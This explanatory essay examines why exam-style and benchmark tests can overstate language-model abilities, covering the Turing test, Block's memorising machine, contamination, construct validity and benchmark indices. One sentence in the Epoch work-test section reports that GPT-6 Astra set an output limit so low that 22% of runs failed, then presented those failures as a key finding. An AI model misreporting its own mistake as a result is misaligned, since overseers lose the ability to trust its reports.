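# Why behavioural tests of intelligence can mislead for large language models

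## What a behavioural test assumes about the test-taker

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. People mostly test what a model can do as they would test a student or a job applicant, by setting it questions and marking the answers. A behavioural test like this judges an ability only from the test-taker's outputs and ignores how the test-taker arrived at them. School exams and driving tests are behavioural tests, and so are nearly all the benchmarks on which AI companies report scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule that people use to compare models.

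Behavioural tests work well enough on people that hardly anyone asks why. They work because of facts about people, not all of which are true of language models. If a model and a law graduate both score 90% on a bar exam, it may still be a mistake to expect them to perform equally well later.

### Turing's game and the ordinary exam

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known behavioural test for machines in 1950, before any machine could take it. He suggested replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a parlour game, whose rules *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs from his original paper. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a man and a woman, and then has to say which is which. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. A machine then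 takes the man's role and plays against a human. The machine does well if interrogators are wrong as often as they were when the man played.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making a correct identification after five minutes. Organisers of later contests treated this figure as the pass mark, but *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on the imitation game, points out that it belongs to a separate forecast about machines around the year 2000. Turing said in 1952 that a machine would need at least another hundred years to pass, which would make little sense if he had set the pass mark at the level he expected by 2000.

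People who accept Turing's test, which judges intelligence from typed answers, think of intelligence as something like fluency in a language, while people who reject it think of a hidden cause, like the germ behind a cold. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) imagines that someone has chatted with Pietro for an hour in perfect Italian, and a friend then says that Pietro isn't really fluent and is just faking it to get a scholarship. The remark is silly, because speaking Italian that well is what it means to be fluent. A cold is different, since a person can cough and stay in bed without having the germ.

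Pietro convinces us partly because we know he is human, and no human could have memorised an hour of replies to whatever anyone might say. Ordinary exams rely on similar background knowledge about people. Even an avid reader gets through only a few thousand books in a lifetime, and unless somebody leaked the paper, a human examinee has not seen its questions with their answers. A pupil who solves twenty quadratic equations has almost certainly learned the method, since that is less work than learning twenty separate answers and will also help with the next equation. People also make mistakes in familiar ways. They slip when tired, misread questions, and get hard questions wrong before easy ones, so a surgeon who has passed her boards does not occasionally confuse basic anatomy.

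These assumptions sometimes fail with people as well. Exam papers leak, and students who cram memorise formulas they cannot use. Examiners have remedies for these familiar problems, such as setting a new paper each year or questioning students orally for half an hour.

### Block's memorising machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes an imaginary test-taker for which none of this background holds. English has a finite number of words, so people could type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour. Block imagines a large, clever, well-funded team going through all these strings and keeping the ones that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. To give the replies a consistent character, the programmers might ask what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said. They record the result on tape.

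When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The interrogator then types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way for the hour, giving a sensible reply to whatever the interrogator types.

Block's machine could pass with any interrogator and any questions, so its success wouldn't depend on luck or easy topics. Yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it prints a good pun, somebody on the team thought of that pun. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends in part on how the system produces it, so two systems could match in every reply they would ever give even if only one was intelligent.

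He supported this with a chess example. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and plays brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Once we know how he does it, the brilliant play is no evidence about Jones, because the moves are the grandmasters'.

Block's own calculation shows that nobody could build the machine. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words. If 10^15 of them make sense, and an hour's conversation takes a hundred sentences, there are 10^1500 possible strings, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block argued that this doesn't matter because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a single conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim, even if it isn't feasible. A defender of the claim might require that the replies be produced without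 any exponential explosion of search. But that is a condition on the machine's internal workings, so adding it concedes Block's point that intelligence depends on how the replies are produced.

### How long a conversation could a machine store?

Someone running a test needs to know whether the test-taker might actually be a memorising machine, not just whether such a machine is conceivable. Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, had a good deal to add on this question.

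Shieber started from the interactive proof, a procedure in theoretical computer science in which random challenges convince a questioner of a claim, with a small and calculable chance of error. He illustrates this with a black dartboard that has one red patch. If 75 of a hundred darts thrown at random land on red, the patch very probably covers more than half the board. The board stands for all possible conversations, and the red patch for those in which the machine replies sensibly. Shieber credits a machine with a general capacity for conversation if it would reply sensibly in more than half of all possible conversations. A machine that falls short of this could still score 75% on *k* random conversations by luck, but the chance is below e^(−k/16), which is about one in 500 for a hundred conversations and about one in 10^27 for a thousand. Good results on a random sample therefore support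 a conclusion about untried conversations.

What this does to a memorising machine is severe. Replies to a known set of conversations take up space in proportion to the size of the set. Replies to half of all possible conversations take up space that multiplies with every word the conversation goes on. The calculation, simplified, runs like this:

1. English carries roughly one bit of information per character (a bit is one yes-or-no choice), because much of each word is predictable from what came before it. That makes about five bits per word.
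2. People talk at about 200 words a minute, which comes to 16.7 bits a second.
3. After *t* seconds there are therefore about 2^(16.7*t*) different conversations that might have taken place, and the machine needs at least one bit of storage for each.
4. A machine with *S* bits of storage runs out after log₂(*S*) / 16.7 seconds.

In 2007 Shieber set *S* to the most information the whole universe could conceivably hold. He allowed one bit for every cube with sides of 10^−35 metres, since reading anything finer would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. This gave 10^184 bits, which he rounded up to 10^200. The logarithm of that is about 670, so a memorising machine as big as the universe would run out of memorised responses after about 670 characters, or 140 words, in less than a minute. Even large errors in *S* hardly matter, because the limit depends on the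 logarithm of *S*. With 10^1200 bits, the machine would last 800 words, the length of a very short essay.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, lowered the estimate of how long a conversation a memorizing machine could sustain. A machine the size of the universe could not reply in time because no signal travels faster than light, so the machine can use only storage it can reach during the conversation. Less usable storage means a shorter conversation, which further reduces the storage within reach, until the figure settles at about 27 seconds. Work on quantum gravity suggests that the information a region can hold depends on its surface area and not its volume, and on that assumption Shieber gets 18 seconds. Both figures assume that the machine stores as much information as physics allows. For a ball one mile in radius, with a terabit in every cubic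 centimetre, the limit is 5.6 seconds, or about nineteen words.

Block's point about the concept of intelligence still stands, and Shieber grants it. A memorising machine is conceivable, so passing the test does not logically entail intelligence. Shieber claimed only that such a machine is no reason to doubt that the test suffices for intelligence, not that he had shown it does. The two disagree less than it first appears, since both can accept that how replies are produced matters. Shieber adds that a free conversation of even moderate length is evidence of how the replies are produced, because it rules out storage.

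### What a fixed list gives away

All of this depends on the questioner being free to ask about anything, and on the test-taker not knowing the questions in advance. Shieber illustrates this with the "cooked demo", in which a demonstrator keeps to topics that the program handles well. The transcript looks exactly like a real pass, so someone who only reads it can't tell that it is no evidence of the program's general capacity. The only sure way to avoid this is to ask the questions oneself.

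A benchmark lacks this freedom by design. Its makers fix the questions so that scores are comparable, and they often publish them online so that others can check the results. If a benchmark has ten thousand questions with answers of 200 words each, the answers come to two million words, or around twelve megabytes, which a cheap phone could store thousands of times over. The storage needed no longer explodes, because nobody will ask a question that isn't on the list. Against a fixed, published list, the memorising machine needs only a text file of answers.

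The protection is also weaker for questions that are new but close to old ones. A stored solution to a textbook problem needs few changes when only the names and numbers differ. Block made a similar point when he remarked that his machine was built to perform perfectly, which no human does. People in a long test get bored, misread sentences and ramble. A machine that only had to do as well as most people might manage with a fairly small stock of stored conversations plus tricks like those in ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that posed as a psychiatrist and would answer "My father is afraid of everybody" with a stock question about fathers. Block thought such tricks would only postpone the explosion, but that may be enough for a test of limited length and subject matter.

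Shieber's numbers apply to a machine that stores every reply separately, not to one that stores a million worked examples and adapts the nearest one. If the second machine could adapt its examples to any question, it would reasonably count as intelligent by Shieber's standard. But if every test question closely resembles a stored example, the test doesn't measure how well the machine handles questions that are less similar.

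### What a language model has read

A language model is closer to the adapting machine than to Aunt Bertha. Its developers first cut text into tokens, short pieces that are often a whole common word or part of a rarer one. The model is an enormous formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The first and usually largest phase of training consists entirely of repeating one step trillions of times. A program feeds the model a passage and adjusts the weights slightly, so that the model would have given a higher probability to the token that actually came next.

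A model fresh from this phase continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further, first on sample conversations, then on judgements about which of two replies is better, and then on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems. This last phase strengthens whatever steps led to a right answer. A reasoning model is one that has learned in this way to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The training corpus is the text from all these phases, and the later phases can easily include problems very similar to those on a benchmark.

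Makers of the leading models seldom publish the size of their training corpora, but Meta did for Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from 2024. Its corpus contained about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. Someone who read 200 words a minute for eight hours every day would read 2.8 billion words in eighty years, so reading the whole corpus would take about four thousand such lifetimes.

The model could not have stored its entire training corpus. The "405B" in its name stands for 405 billion weights, which take up about 0.8 terabytes at two bytes each, while the corpus would fill about 60 terabytes at roughly four characters a token. Because the text doesn't fit, training has to extract regularities from it. The weights can still hold a great deal of exact wording, most likely from passages that appear many times in the corpus, as popular exam questions do. Unlike Block's machine,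 which used only memory, a language model uses some mixture of memory and method, and its answers don't show which of the two produced them.

### The trials of Turing's test

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), judges chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then picked which one they thought was the person. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online platform, who served as either judges or human witnesses. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person in 73% of its games, significantly more often than they picked the real person. They picked Llama-3.1-405B in 56% of its games.

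Those figures depend on a persona prompt, an instruction to play an introverted young person familiar with internet culture and slang. When the models were told only that they were taking part in a Turing test, GPT-4.5 dropped to 36% and Llama to 38%. ELIZA got 23%, more than the 21% for GPT-4o, a state-of-the-art model in 2024. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports a replication with 205 new participants and fifteen minutes instead of five, in which judges took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time.

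Temtsin and colleagues kept closer to Turing's rules. They set no time limit, excluded participants with expertise in AI, and ran 37 games in which a man imitated a woman, as the baseline Turing had asked for. In those games, 16 interrogators identified the players correctly, about what guessing would give. In the 37 games with GPT-4-Turbo, all but one interrogator identified the machine.

Temtsin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the five-minute limit in other studies, since their own interrogators took about fourteen minutes on average. This is not very convincing. Game length did not predict whether their interrogators were right (though with only one wrong answer against the machine, there was little to predict), and GPT-5 still did well over fifteen minutes in the replication. The choice of model and the instructions seem to be a better explanation. GPT-4-Turbo was an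 older system, and it was prompted to use formal language in replies of up to two sentences. GPT-4o lost about four games in five even with a five-minute limit.

Neither result settles much in the 2026 dispute over whether AI already has human-level intelligence. Most judges in Jones and Bergen's games made small talk about the other party's day, opinions and feelings. They took typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human, and the persona prompt supplied such signs. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that what the test measures has changed: "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness." Free questioning protects a test only if the judges use that freedom. In terms of Shieber's dartboard, these judges could aim anywhere but threw most of their darts at one small corner, about which the internet contains a vast amount of writing.

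A pass may also depend on how perceptive the judge is. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, collected answers from people and models to questions about short stories involving deception, irony and misunderstanding. They showed judges one human and one machine answer to the same story, one after the other, and asked which was which. People could still tell GPT-5's answers from human ones better than chance, but less well than they could with GPT-4's. Their sensitivity (a measure on which zero means guessing) fell from 1.36 to 0.77 when the task was to find the machine's answer, and from 1.10 to 0.27 when it was to find the human's. People mostly missed differences that were present in the text. A simple statistical model using features such as length, typos and punctuation separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with about 92% accuracy, and GPT-5 itself scored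 above 2 on both tasks as a judge.

In 1981 Block thought it silly to let the question of whether a machine thinks depend on how gullible its interrogators are. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, for example, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk in private to ELIZA, the program he had written. A benchmark with right and wrong answers removes the gullible judge, but it also removes the questioner who can ask anything, and Shieber relied on that questioner to guard against memorised answers.

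### Three ways a good score can mislead

Recall means producing an answer from text seen in training, word for word or in paraphrase, without working it out. Contamination, the presence of test items or their equivalents in the training corpus, makes recall possible. This violates the assumption that the examinee has read little. A school can keep an exam paper from human candidates by locking it in a cupboard until the morning of the exam. An examiner testing a model would have to keep every item and every close equivalent, such as a forum post asking the same question in other words, out of the trillions of words that the developer gathered from across the internet. The amount by which contamination raises scores differs between benchmarks and has to be measured.

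Even a model that works out its answers may fail on problems slightly different from those it trained on. This is a failure of generalisation, which is success on items that differ from anything seen in training. It breaks the assumption that the test-taker learns in known ways. A pupil has a poor memory and little time to practise, so learning a general method is usually the easiest way to pass the exam, and that method also works on unfamiliar problems. A model with thousands of lifetimes of practice can learn a separate routine for each common type of problem. If it does, solving twenty quadratic equations is weaker evidence that it can solve another one presented in an unusual form. Keeping the exam secret doesn't prevent this, because its items can be new and still be of a familiar type.

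The remaining problem is the rare failure, in which a model gets an item wrong even though it nearly always gets items of that kind right, and nothing visible in the item explains the error. This breaks the assumption that errors follow familiar patterns. Employers expect the human lapses Block lists (misreading, confusion, boredom, a wandering mind), and workplaces use rest breaks, checklists and second signatures to deal with them. A model can do a difficult sum and then get an easy one wrong with no change in tone, and the easy one may look no different from a hundred others it got right.

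Shieber's proof does not rule out rare errors, and he did not intend it to. His general capacity requires sensible replies in just over half of all possible conversations, and he explicitly allows for wrong answers "for incidental reasons". That standard is reasonable for deciding whether something can hold a conversation, but a bookkeeper about to hand ten thousand invoices to a model needs to know whether it will get one in a thousand wrong.

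## Deciding what a test score is meant to prove

A bookkeeper with ten thousand invoices needs a test to show only how often the model will get an invoice wrong. A philosopher might cite the same score when asking whether machines are intelligent, but the test would have to show far more to answer that. Anyone who runs a test or reads about one should start by writing down the claim that the score has to support.

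Suppose a model answers 180 of 200 bar-exam questions correctly. People use results like this to support at least four claims. Each requires everything the claims above it require, plus something more.

| Claim | What it needs in addition |
|---|---|
| The model answered these items correctly. | A correct answer key, a scoring program that works, and a record of the test setup (the instructions, tools and output limits) |
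| It would answer other items of the same kind. | A definition of the kind, a fair sample from it, and items that the model has not seen |
| It has the named ability, such as legal reasoning. | Evidence that the items call for that ability, and that a model without it would mostly fail |
| It is intelligent. | Evidence about many abilities, and a stated meaning for "intelligent" |

The examiner can say that the model would get about 90% of other bar-exam questions right only if the 200 questions are a fair sample of them. If the questions were chosen at random, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 86% to 94%. That interval means little if they were chosen because they were easy to obtain. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Because the AIME forbids calculators, its problems use numbers that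 keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't predict how a model will do with larger numbers.

Concluding from a bar-exam score that a model is capable of "legal reasoning" is a bigger step, because nobody observes legal reasoning directly. A model could answer every bar-exam question correctly and still advise clients badly, if some feature of the questions lets it answer them without doing what lawyers do. Calling the model "intelligent" also requires deciding what the word means, which no amount of testing can settle.

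### How much a pass is worth

A pass is evidence of an ability only to the extent that a model without the ability would probably have failed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, turns this into arithmetic:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(pass | ability) / P(pass | no ability)

The odds are the probability that the model has the ability divided by the probability that it doesn't, so even odds mean 50% confidence. Prior odds are the odds before the test, and posterior odds are the odds after the model passes. P(pass | ability) is the probability that a model with the ability passes, and P(pass | no ability) is the probability that a model without it passes.

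Suppose a model with the ability passes a test 90% of the time, since it may still make mistakes. If the test is public and its questions have been online for years, a model without the ability might pass 60% of the time by remembering answers. A pass is then 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 times as likely if the model has the ability, and someone who started out 50% confident that it does ends up 60% confident. If the test is newly written and a model without the ability passes only 5% of the time, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.05 = 18, and the same person ends up about 95% confident, even with the same score.

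The conclusion also depends on how likely the ability seemed before the test. Someone who started at 10% would be 14% confident after a pass on the public test and 67% confident after a pass on the new one. Two people can therefore see the same pass, reason correctly and still disagree, though a good test brings their estimates closer together.

A fail on the public test is stronger evidence than a pass. A model with the ability has a 10% chance of failing, and a model without it has a 40% chance, so a fail divides the odds that the model has the ability by four, which lowers a 50% probability to 20%. A leaked test can therefore still be decent evidence that a model lacks an ability, even though it is poor evidence that the model has it.

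The values of passes on several weak tests can be multiplied together only if a model without the ability is no more likely to pass one test because it passed another. Ten passes worth 1.5 each would then multiply to about 58, much more than one pass on the new test. But when a single cause explains every pass, such as a training corpus that contains all ten tests, the tenth pass adds almost nothing to the first.

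The 60% and the 5% are invented for the example. In practice, P(pass | no ability) is hard to estimate, because the examiner has to work out what else could produce a pass and how often it would do so.

### Do the items measure the ability?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for things like personality, which nobody can observe directly. They check whether the items cover all the important parts of the ability, and whether scores predict what people later do outside the test. They also check whether scores correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities but not with scores on tests of unrelated ones. For example, a reading-comprehension test is flawed if its scores track eyesight more closely than they track scores on other reading tests.

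Bean and colleagues reviewed how well the makers of language-model benchmarks deal with this. They searched 46,114 papers, published between 2018 and 2024 in six leading conference series in machine learning and language processing, for keywords related to benchmarks and language models. This left 2,189 papers. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out those that didn't fit, and 29 experts checked the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each benchmark, the experts recorded what its makers wanted to measure, what items they used, how they scored answers and what they claimed.

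More than a fifth of the papers did not define the ability being measured. Of the definitions in the rest, 47.8% were contested. People disagree, for example, about what "harmlessness" means. The makers of 12.3% of the benchmarks used only readily available data, and another 27.0% used some. Items came from human exams or other existing sources in 38.2% of the benchmarks, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and only 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity.

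These figures show how well people justified their benchmarks, which isn't quite the same as how well the benchmarks work. A test that doesn't define what it measures may still pick out the better model. The judgements were also somewhat subjective. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The missing statistics are harder to excuse, because on a test of 200 items, a three-point gap between two models may well be luck.

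Bean and colleagues also examine GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. They judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, although contamination has probably raised scores. But its creators also offered it as a way to probe informal reasoning, and said its difficulty came from both reading comprehension and logic. Because a wrong answer could come from either, Bean and colleagues recommend assessing the effect of each. A claim about logical reasoning in general needs further evidence, which more GSM8K questions would not supply.

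### An attempt to put numbers on validity

One of the reviewers, Kearns (2025), later used statistics to look for the abilities behind benchmark scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis released online in February 2026, analyses the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles such as counting objects, spotting sarcasm and tracking things as they change places.

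Psychologists commonly use factor analysis on tables like this to look for a few hidden abilities that would explain why test-takers who do well on one task tend to do well on others. When Kearns applied it to the models, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Other researchers had found something similar in 2024 and described it as an artificial general ability.

Kearns noticed that the factor rose with the number of weights in a model, even though the analysis had no information about size. The psychologists' tool makes no allowance for size because human test-takers have nothing comparable. When Kearns added size to the calculation, five smaller factors replaced the dominant one. The most important covered simple counting and parsing, which improve early as models grow. Another covered judgements about meaning, such as sarcasm, and a third covered puzzles with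 several steps, which mostly the largest models could solve. Kearns also left out each task in turn and predicted its scores from the rest. The version that included size beat an existing method on most of the 19 tasks.

Kearns may be too quick to conclude that the general factor is best understood as a stand-in for model size. Size accounted for only about 47% of the variation in the factor, and larger models may score higher because they are more able, in which case size is a cause of the ability and not an alternative explanation. The improved predictions are better evidence for separate abilities, but they come from one collection of rather contrived puzzles, and Kearns grants that the method shows correlations and not causes. The safest conclusion for someone weighing a claim is that 19 good scores with a common source are much weaker evidence than 19 independent confirmations.

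### Two models that tied on the index

The research group Epoch AI publishes the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Many people use it as a summary of what models can do. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch gave these two and four other models tasks from its own work. Epoch's staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, and none of the six models met the standard on any task.

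*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains the percentages in its account of an earlier round that October. A score is the share of an employee's requirements that the work meets, and Epoch would hand a task over to a model only at 100%. Work that scores 65% fails, because somebody still has to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models under test.

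An index can hide differences between models by averaging their scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports close overall scores for two earlier models, 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. On mathematics GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170, but on software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. An index also depends on which tasks it includes. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and they found that models did worse on open-ended tasks that call for judgement.

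Epoch's own test had only 11 tasks in its October round (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so a model could fall 17 points behind by failing just two of them completely. It would be rash to conclude that Fable 5.2 is the better worker everywhere. Still, an employer with work like Epoch's would probably learn more from a dozen of its own tasks than from the tie on the index.

### From good answers to intelligence

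In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues used test results to argue that it does. Their argument is an inference to the best explanation. When a person talks sensibly and solves problems in many fields, others conclude that the person is intelligent because nothing else explains the behaviour as well. They don't need to look inside the person's head. Chen and colleagues want the same rule for machines. "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates," they write (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

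Chen and colleagues sort the evidence by how demanding it is, as Johnson explains in an article for the University of California. Ordinary conversation is the least demanding level. The next is expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several subjects, and the highest is revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues judged that the leading models had already reached the expert level, and they don't require revolutionary discoveries because very few people make any. They also don't require perfection, mastery of every field or a mind that works like a human one. They grant that models sometimes state falsehoods, but note that people have false memories too.

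Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in the same journal, objects that only the human side of this comparison is a black box. Nobody fully knows how human minds produce clever behaviour, and there is no rival to intelligence as an explanation. But engineers built language models to predict tokens, and Vannacci holds that this mechanism explains their outputs without any need for intelligence. To show otherwise, someone would have to find behaviour that the mechanism can't fully account for.

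No machine could meet that standard, because everything a computer does follows from its program and its data. And if neuroscientists worked out exactly how brains produce speech, the same standard would imply that people had never been intelligent. Gilestro similarly argues in *The Mimicry Trap* that brains are "just" cells passing signals, yet nobody concludes that brains can't reason. We can also know what the training rewarded without knowing what the model learned. Leon Bergen, one of the *Nature* authors, says in Johnson's article that researchers lack a detailed account of how the abilities emerged.

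The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a better version of the objection in a comment on Daily Nous. He argues that an inference to the best explanation should use all the available evidence, including what produced the behaviour. A shopper can normally tell by looking that a piece of fruit was grown, but not after learning that many people are making convincing imitations. In terms of the odds rule, the imitations raise the chance of passing without being the real thing. Training on trillions of human words similarly affects a model's chance of passing, so the same exam score doesn't provide the same evidence about a model as about a person.

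This seems right, but Maudlin goes further, arguing that outputs alone could never be enough because a large enough look-up table could produce them. This is Block's memorising machine. Shieber showed that nobody could build one for free conversation, and a machine that can't be built hardly raises the chance that an unintelligent system will pass the test. Maudlin answers that language models prove an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

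Gilestro proposes combining both kinds of evidence by using what is known about a system's workings to set the prior odds and its behaviour to update them. Knowledge of the workings should probably also affect how much a test result shifts the odds, since a system trained on many exam answers is more likely to pass by recall. Gilestro also asks sceptics to name in advance a test that would change their minds and that they would accept for a human or an animal too. This is fair if believers also say which failures would change theirs.

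Other critics object to the question itself. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, complains that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two were the same. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, sees a related problem in the *Nature* paper, which defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. When critics reply that some of those tasks need a body, Chen and colleagues call this a bias towards humans, though their own definition uses humans as the standard. They could answer that "almost all" allows exceptions, but then they need to say which ones before looking at what the models can't do.

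### Doubts about the tests themselves

Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, argues that benchmarks are a bad guide to general ability. Developers compete on them, so they end up choosing designs and training data that suit the benchmarks, even if no test questions leak. Few benchmark makers show that models with high scores also do well on real tasks. And tasks that require intelligence in people, such as playing chess, often don't require it in machines.

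FrontierMath is a set of unpublished research-level problems that, according to its makers, require deep understanding and creative insight. Fodor argues that this may be true for people, but a model might find the answers through elaborate shortcuts, since they are numbers and nobody grades the reasoning. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, human experts did twice as well as non-experts on the easier questions and four times as well on the hardest. Language models scored about the same on the easier and hardest questions, which suggests that questions are hard for people and models for different reasons.

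Part of this case is out of date. Fodor's evidence stops with OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reasoning models from around the start of 2025 that were then too new to have been evaluated properly. Failures from that period are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. For instance, Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its work test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now use AI for part of that job. Fodor's conclusion that benchmark scores alone don't establish general ability has held up better, and the 17-point gap at Epoch is consistent with it. Scores are still weak evidence of general ability, since a ratio of 1.5 is above 1 and Kearns could predict a model's score on one task from its scores on others.

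Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object specifically to giving machines tests designed for people, such as school exams, IQ tests and personality questionnaires. Psychologists develop these tests by trying out items on a particular group, such as English-speaking adults, and working out what they can infer from the answers about members of that group. A language model doesn't belong to the group, and Sühr and colleagues compare testing one this way to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where nobody would take a reading of zero to mean that the robot is dead.

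The property they want researchers to check is measurement invariance. In its simplest form, psychologists describe the answer to item *i* as

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

Here ξ is the hidden trait, λ_i is how strongly item i reflects it, α_i is the item's fixed starting level and ε_i is noise. Invariance means that test-takers with the same ξ have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. Researchers can estimate λ_i separately for people and for models. If the values differ, equal total scores don't imply equal amounts of the trait.

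Their clearest example is personality. On a questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5, many items are reversed, so that agreeing lowers the score. If half are reversed, a model that answers 4 every time scores 4 on one half and 2 on the other, for an average of 3. Human averages in one reference sample ran from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model appears to have a normal personality. A human-like score is therefore almost no evidence that a model has a personality, because a system without one would very likely get a human-like score too.

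Sühr and colleagues also present the opposing case that benchmarks rank models reliably. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image-recognition benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed a good deal but their ranking held. Sühr and colleagues accept that rankings are reliable for models trained on the same data, but they deny that this supports treating a score as a measure of intelligence or comparing it with a person's.

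Chen and colleagues can partly answer this objection because they don't require a machine to think as people do. A firm that needs exam-style questions answered can count the right answers, whatever λ is. The objection matters when the firm then assumes that a model that matches a lawyer's score will do the lawyer's other work equally well. Even then, a failure of invariance would show only that the human scale doesn't apply to the model. The model might have more or less of the ability than its score suggests, and a fair comparison with people would also need equal conditions.

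Sühr and colleagues borrow advice from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who wanted researchers to put their theories in "grave danger". For the bar exam, this means asking before the test whether a model that had only read old exam papers would pass. If it would, the examiner should find different questions.

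## Checking whether the model has seen the answers

A model trained on a test's questions may still be unable to repeat them. A single appearance among trillions of tokens usually affects the model too little for it to recall the text, though each further appearance strengthens the effect. Evaluators therefore have to find out whether the questions or their equivalents were in the training data, and how much their presence raised the score.

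### How a text becomes recallable

The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reports that memorisation rises more than proportionally with the number of copies of a passage in the training data. Models seldom memorise passages with few duplicates. In one comparison, models trained on an uncleaned corpus generated ten times as much memorised text as models trained on the same kind of corpus with duplicates and near-duplicates removed.

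Memorisation also rises with model size, by roughly the same amount each time the number of weights doubles. *FictionalQA* (2025) notes that larger models also need fewer repetitions to memorise a text. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compares Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights, trained under the same conditions. Given the first 100 tokens of a passage, the smaller model produced continuations that matched the original less closely, and its exact reproductions were too rare for a stable comparison.

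Famous benchmarks are vulnerable on both counts, because their questions appear on many web pages and the models people most want to compare are large.

### Copies, duplicates and practice

An exact copy repeats a test item word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate is a training text that poses or solves the same problem in different words. For example, one item in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, requires a function that flattens a nested list, turning a list that contains other lists into one plain list. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, show a training text containing a program that does the same job with different names and a different method. Anyone who had learned from that text could solve the test item. They also count a more general training problem as a duplicate if learning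 to solve it is enough to solve the item.

An exercise about sorting a list would only be practice, because it shares the item's programming language and style of question but doesn't give away the solution. People practise on past papers, and that is fine if the score only has to show how well they do on papers of that sort. Similarly, a bookkeeper would be glad to hear that a model had practised on a million invoices. Practice is a problem when someone takes the score as a sign of a broader ability, such as reasoning, that the practice didn't improve.

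### Searching the corpus for shared words

Examiners can look for contamination in several ways, and their choice depends mostly on what the developer lets them see.

| Check | Access needed | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for shared word sequences | The training corpus | Exact copies and light edits | Rewordings and translations |
| Search by meaning, with a judge to confirm matches | The training corpus and plenty of computing power | Semantic duplicates | Duplicates in unsearched text, and those the judge overlooks |
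| Ask the model to complete an item from a hint | Ordinary use of the model | Items the model can recite | Items it learned from but can't recite |
| Compare token probabilities | Usually the probability of each token | Signs that a whole dataset was in the corpus | Many single items, rewordings, and contamination in reasoning models |

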